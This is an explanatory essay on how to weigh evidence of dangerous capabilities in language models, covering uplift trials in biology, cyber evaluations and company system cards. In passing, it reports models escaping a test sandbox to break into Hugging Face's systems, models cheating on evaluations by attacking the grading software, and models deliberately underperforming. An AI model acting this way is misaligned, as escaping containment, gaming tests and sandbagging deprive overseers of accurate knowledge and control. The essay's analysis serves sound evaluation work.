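# Have language models shown dangerous capabilities? How to tell real danger from marketing and regulatory capture

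## What counts as demonstrating a dangerous capability

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, carry out long jobs on a computer. Some of the abilities that help a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm of this kind. The companies that build the most capable models test for such capabilities, usually before release, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has done so since November 2023.

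People disagree sharply about how much to believe the warnings from this testing, and each side can point to a real case. When the American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics called this exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5, from rival OpenAI, did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Other critics see such warnings as marketing, or as lobbying for rules that would shut out smaller competitors (regulatory capture). Yet on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno describes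 the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Governments cannot simply wait for the dispute to settle, because models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but late ones may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

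### Capability, propensity, uplift and threat model

Suppose a language model can explain correctly and clearly how a common door lock works, as a library book can. Now suppose a researcher randomly assigns 80 people who have never picked a lock to use either the model or a search engine, with 40 people in each group, and gives each person an hour to open a locked practice door. Twelve people in the search engine group open the door, and 20 in the model group do.

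The difference between those groups is the model's uplift: how much better people do a task with the model than with what they would otherwise use, usually the internet. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the usual tools),

which comes to 50% − 30%, or 20 percentage points. Researchers often give the same gap as a ratio of odds. Here the odds of success are 20 to 20 in one group and 12 to 28 in the other, a ratio of about 2.3. An odds ratio of 2.3 does not mean that people are 2.3 times as likely to succeed.

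"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the term. A paper from RAND, a research organisation, counts any gain in human performance, UK AISI means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between one version of a model and the next. Two "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things. Uplift trials are also easy to spoil, because people in the comparison group may quietly use a chatbot, or the company may update the model halfway through. Even when a trial runs properly, its result applies only to the model, the task and the kind of people tested.

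A model's capability is what it can do when someone directs it, such as talking a novice through picking a lock, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A household robot that can pick locks has a capability, and it also has a worrying propensity if it picks the neighbour's lock when told to fetch some sugar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that we learn little from a successful demonstration about when a system will attempt the task. Capability and propensity also vary independently. According to CSIS, a fully obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, and a disobedient one can be harmless.

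A threat model states who would cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps the AI model makes easier. A burglar has to choose a house, know that it is empty, get through the door and leave unseen. A model that helps pick locks makes only one of these steps easier, and it doesn't help a burglar who can already force the door. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency, describes a similar "threat profile" with four parts: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and the mechanism by which harm would follow. A warning that leaves out the actor or the mechanism is hard to check, because nobody can say what observation would count against it.

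### What was shown, and who showed it

In every case, it matters what someone actually showed and who showed it. What they showed can range from weak to strong evidence.

1. Knowledge. The model answers questions correctly. UK AISI has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology, on which people with PhDs score roughly 40–50%. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, models passed the biologists at the start of 2024.
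2. A single skill. In a "capture the flag" exercise the model has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of them.
3. A whole task in a simulation. UK AISI built a mock corporate network, called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover needs 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.
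4. An effect on real people or on defended systems. In a UK AISI study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). They wrote the protocols; they did not carry them out.
5. Harm in the world, as at Hugging Face.

Evidence gets scarcer further along this list, partly because stronger evidence is dangerous to collect. Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use stand-ins. NIST grades these by how close they come to the real misuse: an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system is a close match, making a harmless organism with properties similar to a weapon's is a safe proxy, and answering general science questions is a distant relative. Close matches are practical for hacking but mostly not for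 biology, which is one reason the evidence on cyberattack is further along the list.

Evidence of real harm often leaves open how much the model contributed, because a criminal who used a model might have managed without it.

A developer testing its own model knows it best and can test it without its safeguards, but it also chooses what to publish and may profit from the impression the results make. Companies report these results in system cards, the documents they publish with a model, and tie them to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. A tester the company picks and pays adds outside expertise, but the company keeps some control over scope and access. An independent body has less reason to please the company, though it may see less of the model. Bengio and colleagues note that outside testers with limited access often miss flaws, so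 a clean report from them does not mean the risk is low. UK AISI, a government body, is a partial exception because developers trust it enough to let it test with their safety filters off, but this access depends on their continued cooperation.

Victims and rivals provide the most persuasive evidence that a danger is real. A rival company would gain by exposing a false boast, so its agreement counts as evidence. A victim has its own logs of what happened. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, so the public account of the attack did not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

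### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has shown that it can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the tester may have handled it badly, and the two look the same from outside. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its case on this difference. It argues that a success sets a lower bound on ability but a failure sets no upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether a tester has got the best out of a model.

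Elicitation is the work a tester does to get the best performance from a model, using tools, prompts, computing power and repeated attempts. It can change a result greatly. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model inside better supporting software. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the first score had understated its ability by a factor of twenty.

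Computing budget matters as much. Testers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop a model after a fixed number. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. Low budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that worried readers care about. If a model's performance is still rising with budget, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

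Performance does not always keep rising with a larger budget. On a set of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can test whether its code runs but has no comparable way to check medical advice. Failure after performance has levelled off is therefore some evidence that a model lacks the capability, though better tools or further training might still improve its results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim without an account of elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should therefore publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions.

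*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what would have to be true for a model's failure on a test to justify calling it safe. The testers must have thought of every route to the harm. Their substitute tasks must be ones that a model capable of the real harm could not fail. They must also have done enough to draw out the model's abilities. For misuse by people, this last condition is demanding but finite, because testers need only do better than attackers would. Testers have an advantage if they can retrain the model and remove its safeguards while the public cannot. That advantage largely disappears with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter. For a model that acts on its own, testers have no human attacker to outdo, and the model might underperform on purpose. UK AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to.

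I find the disagreement over the condition about substitute tasks most useful to readers of test results, because they can check that condition case by case.

NIST says that weak performance on one step of a harmful process can strongly suggest that a model will fail at the whole process. This is true only if the step is unavoidable, since the model may otherwise find a way around it.

Because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, companies often can neither demonstrate a dangerous capability nor rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Such a result reflects the limits of the tests and is a reason for caution, but it does not demonstrate a capability, and headlines tend to omit this distinction.

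Successes need checking too, because a model can appear to solve a task by finding the answer online or attacking the software that marks the test. Such a success would be worthless as a lower bound on the model's ability. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The institute reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score. Cheating also badly disrupted an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests models.

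### From the test to the world

Even a sound lower bound on a model's capability applies only to the conditions of the test. After Mythos Preview took over the mock corporate network, UK AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulation had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is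 speeding past earlier projections*.

Simplified tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. NIST warns that cheap early tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm.

A capability demonstrated under realistic conditions may still add little danger, partly because of safeguards. When UK AISI tests a model with the developer's filters turned off, it measures more than an ordinary customer can get the model to do. How much more depends on the filters. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, but one model took 10 minutes of expert time and another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and in 2025 these models were only 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on hacking tasks. UK AISI has since measured a shorter lag. Safeguards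 on the best model may therefore mainly give defenders time to repair their systems.

The other reason is that attackers may already have tools that serve them better, as NIST observes. Its guidelines cover only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Controls on physical materials may also matter more than any information a model provides.

CSIS illustrates this comparison with a ladder and a gate. The ladder represents an actor's money, training, materials, access and accomplices, and the gate marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A model can add missing rungs. For instance, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so a novice remains far below the gate, while a state with a nuclear industry may gain something useful. On this account, a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint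 in a credible pathway to harm". The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be.

The ladder picture helps show what a test leaves out. Musheno asks evaluators to state the harm, the actor's starting point, the bottleneck that the model weakens, the resulting change in speed, scale or required skill, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. Applying that list to the mock corporate network shows that much of the ladder was in place at the start, because the attacker was already inside and nobody was defending the network. The picture is less useful for measuring how much a model helps. Rungs have no common unit, and the same small amount of help matters enormously to someone who lacks only that but hardly at all to someone who lacks three other things. The picture also assumes that the actor is separate from the tool, whereas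 at Hugging Face the models carried out most of the steps themselves.

Much then depends on what a model is compared with. The sceptics' point about GPT-5.5 concerns what else an attacker could use. It doesn't refute the finding that Mythos Preview has the ability; if anything, it means that two models have it. A company that compares each new model only with the previous one may also find a small added risk every time, while the total risk added, compared with having none of these models, keeps growing.

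## Whether language models help people do dangerous biology

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. o3 scored higher than 94% of the expert virologists who had answered questions in their own specialities. After this result, companies could no longer argue that their models knew less than specialists and were therefore unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

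The score did not show what would happen in a wet lab, where people handle cells, liquids and living samples. Experts wrote the questions, so each one already contained the relevant facts in the right vocabulary. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, describe them to the model, judge the reply and act on it by hand. The part of this that is hard to write down is called tacit knowledge. One of the researchers who later ran a laboratory trial wrote for METR that the open question was whether a novice could "actually use AI to perform wet-lab tasks they could not otherwise perform".

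### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial in Massachusetts to test whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks. It was the largest and longest of its kind.

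Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from a biological field, but none had spent more than two weeks practising the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released Opus 4 to the public with new safeguards against biological misuse, but the models in the trial ran without the companies' safety filters. Everyone first had four hours of training in using a language model. The organisers blocked chatbots on the internet-only group's computers, and only four people in that group later reported using one occasionally.

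Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff provided safety training and goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Making a virus requires all three, so Hong and colleagues announced in advance that they would judge the trial by how many people completed all of them.

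Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

The results for single tasks, which come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look better for the models:

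| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell growing came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at that task, against 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This result deserves less weight, because people do not drop out at random and because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

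The clearest sign that models helped was partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the final one of assembling DNA was reached by a larger share of the model group. Models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, and two charitable funders paid for the study. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered the main measure before the work began, and the scientists who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These precautions left the funders little room to influence the result.

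### Why nine successes leave so much open

Only nine people in the trial completed the core, so the comparison depends on a few individuals. If two more people with models had finished and two fewer without, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and the trial would have seemed to show that models doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

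The trial's planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people finished. With so few finishers in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

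The trial would have detected an effect as large as the planners assumed. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, far below the 40% they assumed. The trial is good evidence against a large effect on novices but very little evidence about a moderate one.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian statistical model, which starts from a loose assumption about the likely effect and revises it in light of the results. The model pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind that was not in the trial, it estimated a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. A ratio of 1.42 would raise a 12% success rate to 17%.

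The upper bound of 2.62 makes it unlikely that the models tripled novices' success at an average task. The bound on the simpler ratio is the same only by coincidence. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it applies only to single tasks, mid-2025 models and users with four hours of training. They warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

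### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them.

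Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but there were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups may be partly noise. The virologists overestimated how well novices would do even without models, perhaps because people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was to learn.

These forecasts bear on the suspicion that companies warn about biology to sell their models. In 2025, people with no model to sell, many of them specialists, also believed that models would help novices a great deal. They were probably wrong about that year's models, but a company that gave the same warning at the time was repeating a common expert opinion.

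Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The survey defined such an outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, including outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small revision was reasonable, since the trial tested only novices and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

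Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different result would change their risk estimates. If a repeat found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters do not expect that soon, predicting that 7% of the group using models would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. On written tests, though, models have tended to improve faster than forecasters expect.

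### A large effect on computer-based tasks

Another study from February 2026 found that language models helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. Some participants had only the internet, and others had several leading models that they could check against one another. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

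Novices with models were right about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their success rate was about 3.4 times higher. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 had beaten the virologists, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

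The comparison with experts was uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no models, while the novices had ample time. The results on the written and multiple-choice tests also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models over two months. That design removes differences in ability between the groups, but ten people are a narrow sample of everyone who might misuse a model.

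The blog post *Novice Uplift?* instead points out that 17% is still a low score, that nobody in the study touched a laboratory, and that the results were noisiest on what its author considers the only real test of dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful applications). The complaint about low scores is weaker than it sounds, because the tests are so hard that experts scored only 22% to 33% on the three that Zhang and colleagues report in detail. The complaint about noise is stronger. On a long virology design problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper on the problem, which left a model less to add. The organisers had also mistakenly left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

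Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use goes further than the evidence, since the figure counts people who did not mention a problem, and a safeguard may have had no reason to block many of the test questions. The models also date from 2025, and the filters have changed several times since.

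### How both results can hold

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate in evidence. They reach different conclusions partly because they count success differently. On a written test, every right answer adds to the score, but the laboratory study counted the core as complete only when a participant succeeded at all three tasks. Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed anyway. Fewer than one in five people in either group managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus. A participant who learned from a model how to grow cells but then failed to assemble the DNA was therefore not counted as a success in the headline figure.

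Written advice also suits some tasks better than others. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

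The trial's result is usually explained by saying that models supply knowledge, while laboratory work depends on skilled hands. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first seemed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and collaborated with RAND, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They looked at the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

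Many of the 56 people with models who were originally counted as choosing correctly had asked for several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Of those, 12 did, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count, which had made clumsy laboratory work appear to be the main obstacle.

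Bad advice may account for some of the failures that people had blamed on inexperience. But someone who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, and these figures cover only the group with models. The internet group did about equally well at this task, so the errors do not show that models made anyone worse off. Still, the models were weak at something that required no manual skill, and developers can correct that kind of weakness by training a better model.

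Users also limited how much the models helped. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The novices sometimes lost points because they didn't trust a correct answer. They were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. Such mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can waste a week.

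In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a sample. METR's author cites such habits as one reason a trial might understate what models can do for people who learn to use them well. Yet participants who used models more heavily or uploaded more images did not do better at growing cells, though more skilful use might have helped.

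Models help most with tasks done on paper. The UK AISI study is consistent with this, since the models in it helped non-experts write virus-recovery protocols.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Many critics of the trial say it tested the wrong people. A complete beginner is missing most of the steps on the CSIS ladder and a trained biologist perhaps only one, so advice that changes little for the beginner might be all the biologist needs. Hong and colleagues give another reason to expect this, which is that people who know a field can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, while novices often can do neither. Their result may therefore be a poor guide to how much a trained person would gain.

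The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. The expected number of successful attacks from a group is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. In an invented example, 1,000 novices try with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, and ten experts try with a 1 in 20 chance each. The expected number of successes is 0.1 for the novices and 0.5 for the experts, so a model that doubled everyone's chances would add five times as much danger through the experts. If there were 100,000 novices instead, it would add more through the novices. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree about the trial can still disagree about the risk.

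Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, question the division itself, arguing that tacit knowledge covers very different skills. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is unwise. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems.

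The trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But 88% of that group failed to produce the virus, which Active Site describes as generally simpler to build than influenza. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. An attacker could, however, take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, none of which the rules allowed.

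If Jia and colleagues are right, the people who matter most may be those with a biology degree and some practice, a large group that the trial did not cover. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is much harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. These trials also need closer oversight, because testing whether models help experts design something new could produce something dangerous.

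### Newer models and later trials

The models tested in the trial are now more than a year old. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short for a laboratory trial. METR's author proposes running such a trial about twice a year and using the results to check whether quicker written tests still predict anything. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one widely used set of biology questions cost, but it took a team of four more than a year.

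Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The researchers think future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible because small improvements at each step compound over a long procedure. If a procedure has ten steps and allows no retries, a person who gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it 11% of the time, while a person who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 35% of the time. The trial's participants could retry, so the real effect would be smaller, but modestly better advice could still raise the completion rate a lot.

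Other tests show that models still have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics research up to the point of a decision, asked them what to do next, and marked their answers against what the laboratory had decided. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. Choosing an experiment is expert work, so this finding bears more on whether a model could replace a specialist than on whether it could guide a beginner through a known procedure. For routine work, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 tasks in reading raw laboratory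 data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in places.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a later, small uplift trial. Novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, but nobody carried out the plans. Some used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total, so everyone else in that group scored about ten points combined.

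Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The data cannot support that conclusion, because comparing two models does not show what either adds to internet access, and a trial this small would detect only an enormous effect. The high scorer might have been lucky, unusually able, or greatly helped by the model, and such a trial should investigate that last possibility. Reflection also has an interest in the reassuring answer, since it ran the exercise to inform the release of its own product. It says that wet-lab trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

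### What the newest system cards conclude about biology

Anthropic now sorts biological and chemical risk into two levels, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the company's tests and had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

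These levels closely match the dispute over novices and experts. CB-1 concerns people with some training, and CB-2 concerns the work of specialists. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's rules, so a verdict of "below CB-2" in September may not mean the same as a similar verdict a year earlier.

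The judgement affects who can use which version of a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair: the public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

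Anthropic's CB-1 judgement and the Active Site trial, in which models gave novices no detectable help in finishing the core tasks, could both be right. They concern different models and different people, since CB-1 is about helping people with a basic technical background, which most of the participants lacked. The trial also counted how many people succeeded, whereas CB-1 is a company's judgement, drawn from a range of tests, about what a model could help someone do. Anthropic is more cautious still about Opus 5.5, saying that it treats the model "as having" CB-1 capabilities. A laboratory trial with a 2026 model and people who have some training would test the judgement directly. If they did no better than similar people with only the internet, and enough of them finished for the comparison to mean something, Anthropic's judgement would look too pessimistic.

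## How AI companies report their own danger tests

Anthropic based its verdict that its 2026 models are at CB-1 largely on tests it ran or commissioned, and outsiders learn about those tests mainly from documents Anthropic wrote. OpenAI and Google do much the same. Readers can often check whether the evidence in such a document supports its conclusion. The May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful case because Anthropic tested the two models side by side and reached different verdicts.

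### Thresholds and system cards

Companies write capability thresholds in advance to avoid deciding in launch week which abilities call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

The thresholds for biology are similar. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold was meaningful help to people with a similar background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google's was giving actors with low to medium resources help that would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic compares its model with the tools of 2023, OpenAI with those of 2021,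 and Google with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, small increases from one model to the next add up in the comparison.

Somebody at the company has to decide what test result would amount to "significant" or "meaningful" help, because these thresholds aren't test scores. A reader would expect to find that reasoning in the system card. Anthropic's card for the two Claude 4 models has 124 pages, 37 of which cover tests for dangerous capabilities. One internal team ran the tests, another criticised the findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. They took the cautious approach of considering the highest score that any version of each model had reached during training.

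### "Crossed the threshold" and "cannot rule it out"

Anthropic uses two kinds of test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so failing it suggests the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it suggests the model has crossed the threshold. A model can easily pass a rule-out test and fail a rule-in test, which leaves the company unable to tell whether the model is dangerous.

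Anthropic's policy, as explained in its *Activating ASL-3 protections*, requires stronger safeguards if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, but the model fell under the second condition. The company therefore released it under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, with filters that scan conversations for weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic called this precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

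Press coverage blurred the difference between a model known to be dangerous and one that might be. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME exclusive, opens with the warning that the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic, and "triggers" in the headline suggests that the model had crossed a threshold. Further down, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says the company is "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo reported the uncertainty accurately, but a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have missed it. Some of the alarm also came from Kaplan, who told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

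The main biology results in the card show why Anthropic hesitated over Opus 4. They also raise a question about Sonnet 4.

| Test | Lines Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written weapons plan: score with the model ÷ score with the internet | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, up to five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
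| Virology task 2, up to five attempts | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
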